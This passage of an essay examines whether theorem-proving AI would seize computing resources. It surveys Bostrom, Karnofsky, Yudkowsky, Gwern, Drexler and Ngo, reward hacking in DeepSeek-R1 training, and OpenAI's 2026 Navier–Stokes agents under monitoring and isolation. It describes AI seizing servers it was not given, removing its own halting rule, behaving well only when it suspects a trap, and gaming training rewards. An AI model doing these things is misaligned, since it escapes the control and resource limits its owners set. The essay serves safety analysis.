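The risk of failure weakens the doubt argument further. Suppose the agent has checked its proof until only a one-in-a-million chance of error remains. Suppose also that it needs the proof to survive, and that its owners would delete the proof if a seizure failed. By the same calculation as before, the seizure is worth attempting only if it is more than 99.9999% likely to succeed. The argument for endless checking therefore needs an agent that is almost certain to win, which Bostrom assumes when he gives it a decisive strategic advantage. The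 exception is an agent whose goal counts a proof as achieved forever, whatever happens to it afterwards. A failed seizure would not undo that agent's success, so it might attempt one even to remove a one-in-a-million doubt.

A proof checker such as Lean reduces the doubt but can't remove it, because the checker could have a bug, the hardware could fail, or the agent could misread the result. As one commenter on *A Little Puzzle about Termination* put it, no finite amount of information can move a consistent reasoner from unsure to completely certain. Another suggested that even an AI told to calculate pi to ten decimal places would use up everything within its reach to check the answer. This seems right for a maximiser that faces no penalty for further checking, but machine checking makes a large difference if there is even a small penalty. If Lean brings the doubt down to one in a billion,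 another round of checking with a penalty of one millionth isn't worth running.

A program can also stop without being certain. *A Little Puzzle about Termination* pointed out that an agent built to halt when its confidence passes some level doesn't need to know that it has passed that level, because its code halts it automatically. A prover that searches until Lean accepts a proof and then shuts down works this way. Commenters replied that an AI able to rewrite itself might remove such a rule, because the rule stops it from doing what its goal favours. The rule is safer in a program that can't edit its own code, or whose goal gives it no reason to remove the rule.

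Bostrom had another objection to stopping at "good enough". Suppose the agent accepts the first plan it judges to have at least a 95% chance of success. In the model, three units of computing would be enough. But converting the solar system also has at least a 95% chance, and if the agent thinks of that plan first, it will accept it. This shows only that the rule doesn't guarantee a sensible plan, not that the agent will choose a terrible one. An agent that considered plans using less computing first would stop at about three units, and Bostrom accepted that there might be better ways to build an agent of this kind.

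On the whole, the doubt argument works for the agent it describes, but that agent is unusual in that it gives up nothing by seizing resources and has almost no risk of losing. The Riemann version also depends less on the argument than the paperclip version does. Making 32 paperclips plainly doesn't take a planet's worth of machinery, so only doubt could make the agent want more. An agent working on an unsolved conjecture has a reason to want more computing power before it has found anything.

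### Three reasons an AI might hold back

If an AI works on a theorem and doesn't seize any computers, at least one of the premises must be false in its case. It may not have the kind of goal that would make seizing computers worthwhile, or it may have the goal but no way to get them. Or it may have both and judge that the attempt isn't worth the risk.

An AI may lack such a goal because it gives weight to people's wishes, or because its goal includes a penalty. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post by Responsible Intelligent Systems on a Utrecht University website, argues that ordinary algorithms don't have goals about the world at all. A chess program searches among chess moves, and its goal has meaning only within that search space, so more computing power would never make theft one of its options. The same is true of a simple theorem prover, which searches among logical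 steps. The post also raises the question of algorithms with a wider search space. Once a program can run commands on a networked computer, breaking into a server is one of the things it could do, and the objection is much weaker.

Suppose an agent like the one in the argument thinks it has a 5% chance of successfully seizing a server. It stays within its limits when its budget gives it a 30% chance of finding a proof, but tries to seize the server when its budget gives it only a 1% chance. Its goal and abilities are the same in both cases, but the smaller budget makes the task harder. Researchers who saw it only on the easier task could mistake its caution for good values.

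Two changes to the conditions would help separate the three explanations. One is to give the AI an easy and apparently risk-free way to take extra computing. The other is to leave its access as it was and give it a task it can't do within its budget.

| Reason for holding back | With an easy and apparently safe way to take computing | With an impossible task and the same access as before |
|---|---|---|
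| It has no such goal | Takes nothing | Takes nothing |
| It isn't able to | Takes it | Takes nothing, though it may try |
| It isn't worth the risk | Takes it | Takes it, or at least tries |

Researchers would also need to check that the AI can use the easy route, for example by giving it permission and seeing whether it succeeds. Otherwise they could mistake a lack of skill for a lack of interest. They would also need to check that it understood what it was allowed to use, since an AI that misread its permissions might take a server without having anything like the goal in the argument.

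The AI's beliefs about the risk are the hardest thing to control. An agent that suspects a trap will leave an unguarded server alone, so it will look just like an agent with no interest in the server. The treacherous turn raises the same difficulty, and Bostrom had already warned in 2012 against trusting an AI that behaves well only because cooperation serves its goal.

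## Plans for a theorem prover that stays within bounds, 2012 to 2021

Bostrom's argument starts from an agent whose final goal is a proof. Between 2012 and 2021, several writers disagreed about whether a machine that could prove hard theorems would have to be such an agent. Most were discussing advanced AI in general, but even some pessimists treated theorem proving as one of the easier cases to make safe. These writers had very little to observe, because no language model could yet do serious mathematics.

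### A tool that displays its answer

Holden Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known proposal in May 2012. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend donations to the institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded. He objected, among other things, that the institute assumed any advanced AI would be an agent, and argued that it could be a tool instead. His example was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver to decide.

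In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating, from the data they have, which action would most increase some chosen quantity. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. Karnofsky thought it was a mistake to describe a tool as wanting anything, and he saw no reason to expect it to deceive its user. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave out the instruction to act. He pointed out that almost all existing software could run this way. He also complained that Omohundro's 2008 paper defined an AI as a system that pursues goals by acting in the world, which was the premise Karnofsky disputed.

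Theorem proving is an unusual case for the distinction between tools and agents because a proof, unlike a route, leaves nothing to carry out once the program has displayed it. The difference therefore lies in what the program does during the search. If it calculates that a thousand more processors would double its chance of success, an agent gets them if it can, whereas a tool displays the estimate and its owner decides whether to pay.

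Karnofsky answered a similar objection from people who said that a tool would need to gather data to score its options, which is already a way of acting. He replied that a tool treats its existing data as fixed. If more would help, it can show what it suggests collecting and why, and people can let it skip their review once experience shows that a particular step is safe. Others objected that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that anyone in that much of a hurry would also ignore theories of safe AI, so the remedy was to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

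### Yudkowsky's reply

By September 2012, Yudkowsky had replied that "display the answer in a user-friendly way" was much easier to say in English than to write as a program, though he didn't claim that a tool was impossible or even a bad idea. The program needs a rule for choosing between explanations. If the rule is to pick explanations that leave people with accurate beliefs, the program has to model its users and choose its output for the effect on them. People might also be unable to check some answers. If a machine recommended a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, doctors might have no way to confirm that it would work.

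He also doubted that a powerful planner could rely on a fixed search procedure like the one in Google Maps. His example was the Rubik's Cube. Researchers took fifteen years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another fifteen to find a computer method that solves every position in 20 or fewer. They did it by studying the puzzle's structure and inventing new algorithms. To do better, a machine would have to do original research and write its own programs.

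A proof checker solves most of the problem of explanation, because nobody has to trust the machine's account of why a proof works. But it doesn't make the research any simpler. A machine working on the Riemann hypothesis would be more like a researcher with a computing account than a route planner, because it might need to write programs, run them and investigate the results, all of which uses computing power.

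The short post *Tools want to become agents* raises another difficulty. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the owner's resources, that plan may be to let the AI act, because the AI is one of those resources and may be the most powerful. Asked how to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an honest tool might recommend that the owner give it a data centre and let it run for a month. This isn't resource-seeking, because the owner can refuse. But that protection depends on the owner's judgement, and an owner who has already accepted fifty recommendations may not read the next one carefully.

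### Would agents win anyway?

The essayist Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that even if people could build safe tools, they would eventually replace them with agents. One reason is economic. If a person who approves every decision accounts for half the delay in a trading program, faster software can at most double the program's speed, so a competitor who removes the person has a large advantage.

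This matters less for a single great theorem. If a search takes 99 hours and a person then spends an hour running the checker and looking at the result, removing the person would save only 1% of the time. But if the person had to approve each of ten thousand intermediate steps, the approvals would probably take longer than the mathematics, and the owner would soon let the program proceed by itself. Owners are therefore under pressure to give a prover freedom during the search. They are under much less pressure to let it decide whether to rent another data centre, because that decision is rare and they have to pay the bill.

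Gwern's other reason is that agents are better at thinking. A program gets better results if it can choose which parts of a problem to focus on, how long to compute, which data to learn from, and when to consult a database or run other software. An agent can also behave like a tool by taking no outside action, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool on any task. In mathematics, a prover that can abandon a hopeless lemma or write a quick program to test a pattern should beat one that follows a fixed procedure.

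This seems right as a claim about performance, but Gwern uses "action" very broadly, to cover both a neural network's choice of which words in a sentence to weigh most heavily and a search of the internet for new data. Gwern thinks no sharp boundary separates an algorithm from its environment. In the Riemann scenario, however, a compute budget is such a boundary, and a prover can switch between lemmas as often as it likes without crossing it. Gwern gives good reasons to expect successful provers to make many choices for themselves, but showing that they would exceed their budgets takes a further argument.

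### Oracles

An oracle, in this literature, is an AI that only answers questions. Gwern summarises what Bostrom concluded about oracles in *Superintelligence*. People can confine an oracle fairly easily, and they can check some of its answers with little effort even when the answers were hard to find. But an oracle might manipulate its users into asking easier questions. It might also change the world to make its questions easier to answer, as a powerful enough weather forecaster could make a forecast come true. Its understanding of "resources" or "staying inside the box" might change as it learned more about the world. Even an oracle that worked perfectly could give its operator immense power to misuse.

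Mathematics removes some of these problems. If the owners choose the theorem in advance, the oracle can't swap it for an easier one. Nothing the oracle does to the physical world can change whether a zero of the zeta function lies on the critical line. The problem of resources remains, and it is the most important one here. An oracle told to use only its own computers might come to count any machine it can log in to as its own.

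Yudkowsky took confinement much further in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, an unfinished page for the online encyclopedia Arbital. It presents a conversation between Alice, who proposes safe designs, and Bob, who looks for flaws in them. Alice starts with an oracle in a sealed chamber on the Moon, connected to Earth by one radio link. Bob worries that the oracle could manipulate the people who read its answers. Alice limits the answers to a few bits, and Bob replies that even a choice between two policies could steer the future towards a hostile AI.

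Alice ends with an AI that outputs only proofs. It works like this:

1. People choose a theorem in advance and state it in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, a standard set of axioms from which mathematicians can derive almost all ordinary mathematics.
2. The AI tries to produce a formal proof from those axioms.
3. The proof goes into a mechanical verifier, and no person reads it.
4. The verifier outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't.
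5. Thermite, a mixture that burns hot enough to melt steel, destroys the verifier.

People learn only a single 0 or 1. The AI can't persuade or threaten anyone, since nobody sees what it wrote, and it can't pass off a false theorem as a true one unless the verifier has a bug. It could still withhold a proof, and one commenter on Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* observed that an AI can cause trouble by sometimes declining to answer. The same commenter compared the device to a good SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make a complicated logical formula true.

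Bob agrees that the complete system "might actually work" but says it is now useless. Alice suggests asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, and Bob asks how that would save the world. He accepts that certain fields of mathematics would be decades ahead if people had always had such a box, but says his own institute's research would be perhaps a week or a month ahead, because most of the work there is thinking up the right theorems. Alice proposes letting the AI suggest theorems too. Bob objects that this would give it a rich channel for influencing how people design later AIs. Yudkowsky concludes that a restricted AI often turns out either less safe or less useful than it first seemed.

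Yudkowsky called the machine "useless" because he was judging it by whether it could protect the world from other, less restricted AIs, and very little of mathematics would help with that. But a person who only wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, like the one in the original story, could get the answer from this box and survive. Yudkowsky, who named the catastrophe in 2001, had thus described a machine that might settle the hypothesis without causing it.

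The design's safety comes from the box, which denies the AI the means to do harm but doesn't change its goal. The AI inside could have a proof as its only final goal and place no value on human life, in which case it would take the solar system apart if it could. If somebody connected the same AI to the internet to look up papers, restricting its output to proofs would offer much less protection, because it could act on other computers during the search.

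### Bounded tasks as the normal case

K. Eric Drexler argued that writers on superintelligence had started from the wrong picture. They had imagined something like an idealised human decision-maker, when they could have looked at how people produce and use AI. In his EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he said that AI systems perform tasks that somebody supposedly wants done, "in bounded time with bounded resources". In a long report of the same title for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) described a future built from such systems, which he called "comprehensive AI services". Many systems would each provide some service, including developing new systems, and together they could do whatever people had expected of a single superintelligent agent.

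Drexler's case against a general drive to acquire resources begins with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. If great intelligence can go with almost any goal, it can also go with a modest, bounded one. Drexler argues that some goals don't lead to the usual instrumental goals, and that bounded goals are enough to provide a full range of services. For example, if a system's goal is to make its best attempt at proving a lemma in one hour on one machine, acquiring a second machine would not help it achieve that goal.

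He also argues that a collection of services is not equivalent to one agent that maximises a utility function, even if each service acts as a rational agent within its own narrow task. A project to prove the Riemann hypothesis might have one system that proposes lemmas, many that try to prove them, and a checker. The people running the project want a proof, but no system needs to have that as its final goal. The systems also don't need to improve themselves, because developing better provers is a separate service.

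Finally, Drexler disputes that harder optimisation always makes an AI more dangerous. Optimising a system for a bounded task can constrain it and focus it more closely on that task. A prover with an hour to work loses a sixth of its time if it spends ten minutes planning to acquire servers. If the plan can't help within the hour, training for speed should eliminate it. Scott Alexander illustrated the general idea in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) with a superintelligent version of Google Translate, which would easily handle multilingual puns but would not aim to take over the world, or even to get better at translating.

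The best reply is that people can limit a task without the system adopting that limit as part of its goal, which leaves it with a reason to get past the limit. Drexler describes how customers assign work, and a customer can rent a prover for one hour, but the prover's goal during that hour depends on its training. If training rewards all valid proofs equally, including those that used an extra machine nobody had offered, it may teach the system to look for extra machines. Drexler's point about optimisation then counts against his argument, because finding extra machines helps the system score well.

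Slate Star Codex raised a related worry about society, that AI services might naturally be better at objective targets, such as maximising clicks on a website, than at vague ones, such as giving the site's users something of value. Theorem proving has one of the most objective targets, since a checker either accepts a proof or rejects it. The instruction to use only what the trainers meant the prover to use is much vaguer. If trainers grade the proofs carefully but are careless in grading how the prover got them, they could end up with a system that is excellent at proving theorems but uses things it wasn't meant to use.

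Drexler wrote that his model would reduce the difficulty of controlling advanced agents but not remove it, and he called for further study of how to avoid agent-like behaviour that nobody had designed. He also accepted that instrumental goals can arise as what he called "tropisms", tendencies in a system's behaviour that don't require anything like a will, such as a plant's growth towards the light. The distinction is useful in theory, but it might matter little to someone whose server such a system had taken over.

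### Ngo and Yudkowsky on what a proof requires

A task can have a limit even if the machine has to learn something dangerous to do it. The AI researcher Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about this possibility in online chats in September 2021. Ngo, the more optimistic of the two, asked whether Yudkowsky's view of intelligence ruled out AIs that make dramatic progress in mathematics "without killing us all".

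Ngo imagined training an AI on theorems, perhaps with one system setting problems for another to solve. He expected that it could become far better than any human at proving theorems "without having goals about real-world outcomes". He thought people seek power largely because evolution rewarded it. Our ancestors had to survive in a harsh environment and compete within their groups, but a system trained on mathematics does neither. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could already do some reasoning without being much of an agent.

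He also thought that a system would tend to lack skills it had never needed. An AI trained on experiments lasting hours or days might understand them very well and still lose track of what it was doing over a month. Ngo began his written case later that September, *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, by observing that AI had solved several "grand challenges" with systems far less general than people had expected to need.

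Yudkowsky replied that Ngo was likely to underestimate how much theorem proving has in common with other kinds of thinking. Humans did not evolve to do mathematics, so they prove theorems by adapting the reasoning their ancestors used to make stone handaxes and deal with other people. If a machine learned to reason about mathematics as deeply, he thought, that ability would more plausibly extend to making handaxes and manipulating people. He compared this to a system that is very good at driving red cars, which will almost certainly be able to drive a blue one even if it never has.

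The comparison is about ability, and a system that could drive a blue car doesn't necessarily do so. Yudkowsky made this point himself, but he thought it was already dangerous for a system to have the ability so readily available. He expected the likely successors of current AI to be "extremely liable" to generalise to taking over the world once they were superhuman enough at almost anything.

But he made a large exception for formal proofs. If people needed only a machine-readable proof of one theorem slightly beyond human reach, he thought a "shallow" mind might be able to find it. His example was the ABC conjecture, which concerns how the prime factors of two whole numbers relate to those of their sum. The shallow system would make up for its lack of depth by memorising an enormous number of fairly superficial proof patterns and by searching. He wasn't sure that this would work, but nothing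 in his view of intelligence ruled it out.

He pointed out that human mathematics is full of goals, because people prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. A machine would also need something to direct its search. But that component might not have to reflect on itself, and he found it plausible that a superhuman formal prover with no agency would be much easier to build than other powerful AIs. Goals within a proof also differ from goals in the world. A prover that needs a lemma has an instrumental goal in a limited sense, and it can pursue that goal without any representation of computers.

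Yudkowsky said science was harder for three reasons. People have to understand and judge the results. The AI has to model the real world to form hypotheses about it. And it often has to design experiments, which means planning actions for their effects. Pure mathematics seems to require none of this. But he suspected that humans use some of their reasoning about the real world when they do mathematics, and that the two might be impossible to separate. His exception also assumed that nobody needed the machine to explain its proof.

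Ngo thought that the ability to plan effects in the world came in degrees, and that training data could determine how much of it a system had. Yudkowsky thought the amount mattered less than the machinery needed to have any. He said that asking people in the sixteenth century for one mRNA vaccine would be asking for nearly as much as a hundred million. Ngo then suggested a system that only writes plans for people to read, much like Karnofsky's tool. Yudkowsky asked why passing a plan through humans would make it any safer. When Ngo described a planner that works on hypothetical situations, Yudkowsky accepted that it might be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. But he said it was "only one line of outer shell command away" from something much worse, since someone could easily add the instruction to act that its programmers had left out.

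The evidence available in 2021 could not settle the matter. Yudkowsky attributed GPT-3's lack of agency to its shallow patterns, and he suspected scaling alone would not turn such models into a true general intelligence. In a later conversation (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021), he granted that GPT-3's abilities were some evidence for a rival view. He and Ngo were closer on theorem proving than their general disagreement suggests. Both thought a superhuman prover without dangerous goals was possible, but they disagreed about how far training could go before it produced something else.

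### What each position implied

None of these writers made a dated forecast about the Riemann hypothesis, but each position suggests what people should see when a machine proves a great theorem. The expectations in this table are inferences from their arguments.

| Position | What one would expect to see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky: advanced AI can be a tool | The machine displays a proof, and people decide on any request for more data or hardware | Only machines that act without approval succeed |
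| Gwern: agents outperform tools | The successful prover chooses its own steps and uses outside software with little supervision | A fixed procedure under close supervision does equally well |
| Yudkowsky on the proof-only AI: a sealed prover might be safe but would achieve little | A sealed prover settles the theorem harmlessly, and the world is no safer from other AIs | A sealed prover does harm anyway, or its theorem makes the world much safer |
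| Drexler: bounded services are enough | Several systems finish separate tasks with the resources people assigned to them | The systems regularly take more, or only one open-ended agent can do the job |
| Ngo: mathematical skill can far outrun agency | The prover is superhuman at mathematics and much weaker at pursuing goals in the world | Training on mathematics alone produces a capable and ambitious planner |
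| Yudkowsky in 2021: deep reasoning generalises | Either a shallow prover relies on memory and search, or a deep one is also good at planning and at handling people | A prover reasons deeply about new mathematics but can't learn to do much else |

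## How language models came to solve hard mathematics on a budget, 2024 to 2026

The language models that later proved hard theorems were reasoning models. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, writes that OpenAI got its first convincing results with them in mid-2023. He and a colleague stayed at the office that night, trying to take in that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves. OpenAI published few details of its method, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, described one at length. With this method, a model can become good at mathematics without anyone giving it the goal of proving a particular theorem.

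### Training on answers that a program can check

DeepSeek began with a language model that had learned to predict text, and gave it questions with known answers. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, each at most 32,768 tokens (about 25,000 words) long. A simple program then compared each final answer with the correct one or, if the task was to write code, ran the code against a set of tests. The model also earned credit for putting its answer in the required format, but nobody graded the reasoning.

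Training then made the model more likely to produce the attempts that had scored above average for that question, and less likely to produce the others. The size of each adjustment depends on the attempt's *advantage*, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the 16 scores are spread).

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. Leaving out the credit for format, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one attempt is right, it gets +3.87, so a rare success has a stronger effect. If all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

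A right answer gets the same score whether it took 2,000 tokens or 30,000. Checking an answer a fifth time doesn't raise the score unless the check changes the answer. Each episode ends and training moves on to other questions, whereas Bostrom's paperclip maker keeps counting because nothing ends its task. The first model that DeepSeek trained this way, R1-Zero, made about 5.3 million attempts during training. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

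DeepSeek graded the answers with fixed rules because it had found that neural-network graders encouraged *reward hacking*, in which a model gets high scores in ways its trainers didn't intend. It later used such graders to train the finished model, R1, on general requests that have no single right answer. But it used graders that scored answers by people's preferences only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because it found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

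### Why the answers grew longer

R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, although nobody rewarded length. The journal version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), reports that the model increasingly went back over its own steps and tried alternatives. At one point it suddenly began to use "wait" much more often.

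After about 8,200 of the 10,400 training steps, DeepSeek's trainers doubled the limit to 65,536 tokens per attempt. Answer length and accuracy both jumped, so the old limit had probably been cutting some useful work short.

Other groups soon tried to reproduce the result. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of their work, reports that answers settled at about 9,000 tokens in one project with a limit of 24,000, and at about 5,000 in another with a limit of 16,000. An answer that reached the limit could receive no reward, even if its reasoning was sound up to that point. A third group raised its limit in stages from 8,000 to 24,000 tokens, and its model improved each time.

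Whether answers grow longer seems to depend on the task. *Rank-R1* (2025) describes similar training for a model that ranks documents by their relevance to a search, and its answers did not become noticeably longer. The task may have been too easy to need much reasoning, or the model may already have reasoned well enough. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) reports that directly rewarding longer answers to questions about images made the answers much longer but hardly more accurate.

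The models learned to write more where writing more had raised their scores. This is not resource-seeking, because people had already allotted the tokens. Their token use doesn't seem to grow indefinitely either, since the answers settled at roughly a third of the limit. Those lengths are presumably averages, though, and some attempts at hard questions may have used every available token. The behavior resembles Drexler's tropisms, tendencies that don't require anything like a will.

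But the same training could teach a model to take resources it wasn't given. R1-Zero could only write text, so tokens were the one resource it could use more of. Suppose a later model can also run commands on a network, and 2 of its 16 attempts at a problem use an idle server that nobody offered. Both get the right answer, and so do 2 of the other 14. Each right attempt again has an advantage of +1.73, so the attempts that used the server average +1.73, while the others average about −0.25. Training will make the model more likely to use the server next time, even though no trainer wanted this and the model may never have had a goal involving servers.

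The trainers can prevent this by giving such attempts a low score if they notice them, but a program that checks only the final answer won't detect them.

### Buying success with more attempts

After training, developers who use a model set further limits. They can cap the number of tokens in an answer, and the software then stops the text at the cap even if the model has not finished. They also choose how many attempts to run, how many subagents the model may start, and which tools it can use.

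Suppose a model has a 2% chance of proving some theorem in one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that 100 of them all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one proof is about 87%. An even chance takes 35 attempts, and a 99% chance takes 228. If an attempt costs $10, the owner can buy an 87% chance of a proof for $1,000 or a 99% chance for $2,280. None of the attempts includes a request for more computing. A short script can start all of them, and each copy of the model can run without information about the others.

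Generating many attempts works best when a checker such as Lean can pick out the correct proof. Without a checker, it is hard to tell which of a hundred confidently worded arguments is right. For questions with a short answer, taking the most common answer is a partial substitute. Doing this raised R1-Zero's score on the high-school contest from 77.9% to 86.7%.

The attempts also have to be independent, but copies of one model may all miss the same idea. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model cannot prove the theorem at all, and otherwise each attempt has a 4% chance of success. A single attempt still succeeds 2% of the time on average, but 100 attempts now give only a 49% chance of a proof, and no number of attempts can raise it above 50%. Exceeding that limit requires a better model or more varied approaches.

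The whole arrangement differs from the agent in the scenario on several points.

| | The agent in the scenario | A reasoning model trained and used this way |
|---|---|---|
| What produced its behaviour | A final goal of having a proof | Scores on millions of separate attempts |
| When the work ends | Perhaps never, since some doubt always remains | When the model answers or reaches its limit |
| What follows a failure | The agent looks for more computing power | People decide whether to pay for another attempt |
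| Who sets the amount of computing | The agent, as far as it is able | The people who run the model |
| What it can act on | Anything within its reach | Text, and any tools that people connect |

Most of the right-hand column describes what people do with the model, which doesn't establish what the model has learned to pursue. Training in short episodes gives a model no obvious reason to care about anything after the episode, but a model could still come to do so. If one did, its token limit would be an external obstacle to its goal rather than part of the goal. The situation in the last row has also changed a lot since DeepSeek's paper. R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator. By 2026, models working on mathematics could run programs, consult stored copies of web pages and send one another messages.

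### From school contests to research problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the best secondary-school students, sets six problems over two days and allows four and a half hours a day. In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. They solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others, and people first had to translate the problems into a formal language. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, enough for gold, working in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit.

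Research mathematics followed within about a year. The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with checkable answers from the research organisation Epoch AI, was about 5% in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version. In May 2026, AI produced a result on the unit distance problem, posed by Paul Erdős in 1946, which concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a flat surface.

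### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes problem was the first of the open Millennium Prize Problems to be solved. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves, and engineers use them to design aircraft. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time, at which point the equations would no longer describe a real fluid. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that it can. The company's system had found a vortex that shrinks and stretches as it speeds up.

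The proof uses a smooth outside force acting on the fluid, which the official statement of the problem allows. Scientific American reported that the problem as written is solved, but that some experts may call this a loophole because they had imagined the problem without one. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the proof by far the most important an AI model had produced.

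OpenAI says its staff heard rumours on 1 September that somebody had resolved two Millennium problems. They were training a new model that was doing remarkably well on mathematics, so they set it to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes the chief executive, Sam Altman, explaining the decision: "We were curious if ours could do it too."

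The system consisted of many copies of the model working as agents. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet, and exchange messages with other agents in their group. The staff asked some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and other groups to prove that it doesn't. As a warm-up, the staff also posed a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents answered the Euler question in about 50 hours, which surprised the staff.

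The staff now thought Navier–Stokes was the most promising problem. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged groups of agents to try different approaches, and later used another OpenAI program, Codex, to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them on. When a further-trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once, and it finished 88 hours after the first agents had started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

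In the scenario, the machine decides that a problem deserves more hardware, whereas here people made that decision. They moved computing to where they thought it would help most, as a rational agent would under Omohundro's resource balance principle. OpenAI doesn't mention the agents asking for more computing. The agents did have a lot of freedom within the search, and Smithsonian Magazine described them as working "largely autonomously". They chose many of their own steps and used outside software, which fits Gwern's argument about performance well, but people kept control of the budget.

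The agents used about 130 billion output tokens on Navier–Stokes, more than 4,000 times as many as Claude used in its August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, and sent one another 2.7 million messages. Across all the problems, they used about 300 billion tokens. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that this would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, though nobody outside OpenAI knows what the unreleased model costs to run. At the same price, the Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million. Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, estimated that the Navier–Stokes computation cost about $2.7 million. Both Navier–Stokes estimates are well above the $1 million prize, which OpenAI said it did not intend to claim.

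### Hundreds of results in a day

The mathematician Häggström (2026) writes in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026, each solving a well-known open problem. Three more results followed on 26 October, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers must take to solve certain logic puzzles. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI described its manuscripts as a form of "raw research data" and said it had asked outside experts to organise groups to understand the new ones.

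To gauge how unusual this was, Binder ranked open problems by how often mathematicians mention them in the titles and abstracts of papers. AI, or people with heavy help from it, resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to December 2026. That was more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a full year was four. Explicit counterexamples, which can be found by luck, made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the problems that people had resolved over the previous decade.

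Most of this work took surprisingly little computing. Binder estimates that finding a solution cost an average of $110 for the nine ordinary problems with usable data. Navier–Stokes took about 24,000 times as much computation as the average for those nine. He calls the estimates highly uncertain because the companies publish little of the information he needs. The estimates also leave out whatever the companies spent on problems the models failed to solve.

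Binder puts the average cost of writing a solution in Lean at $940, more than eight times the average cost of finding one. The ratio is rough because the two averages come from different sets of problems, but it suggests that people often spend more on removing doubt about a proof than on finding it. Unlike Bostrom's agent, they stop paying once Lean accepts the proof, or soon afterwards.

These costs also weaken the machine's motive in the story for taking computing resources. If a typical open problem takes a few hundred dollars' worth of computing, a model's owner can easily provide more than enough, and the model has little to gain by taking any. More computing did help with Navier–Stokes, which is consistent with the argument, but a few million dollars' worth was enough.

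### What the reports say about conduct

The published accounts cover what the models proved in much more detail than how they behaved. DeepSeek's safety tests dealt mainly with harmful content, such as instructions for making explosives. Guo and colleagues rated the model's safety as moderate, about level with an OpenAI model from 2024. This rating doesn't show whether the model would take computing power, which it had no means of doing. The researchers' remarks on reward hacking are more relevant, because they show that training can produce and reinforce shortcuts the trainers didn't want.

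OpenAI wrote one sentence about safeguards for the Navier–Stokes agents, saying that it had kept the same strict measures as in all its evaluations of advanced models, "including monitoring and isolation". It didn't say how often the monitors had raised an alarm, or whether any agent had tried to get around the isolation.

Those numbers would be useful because running so many agents can make rare misconduct likely, just as it can turn a 2% chance of a proof into a likely success. If each of 10,000 agents independently had a one-in-10,000 chance of trying to take something it wasn't given, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them tried. At one in 1,000, about ten would try. A clean record for the whole group would therefore be fairly strong evidence of good behaviour, provided that the monitors could detect an attempt. OpenAI's sentence is weaker evidence because it describes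 the precautions and not what the monitors detected.

The public dispute over Navier–Stokes was about people's conduct. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on related problems with Alpöge for almost a year, using both Claude and Codex. According to Willison, Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on their Codex sessions, and said he got no answer. OpenAI later wrote that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. If that did happen, the company would have put the data into the training, so it wasn't resource-seeking by the model.

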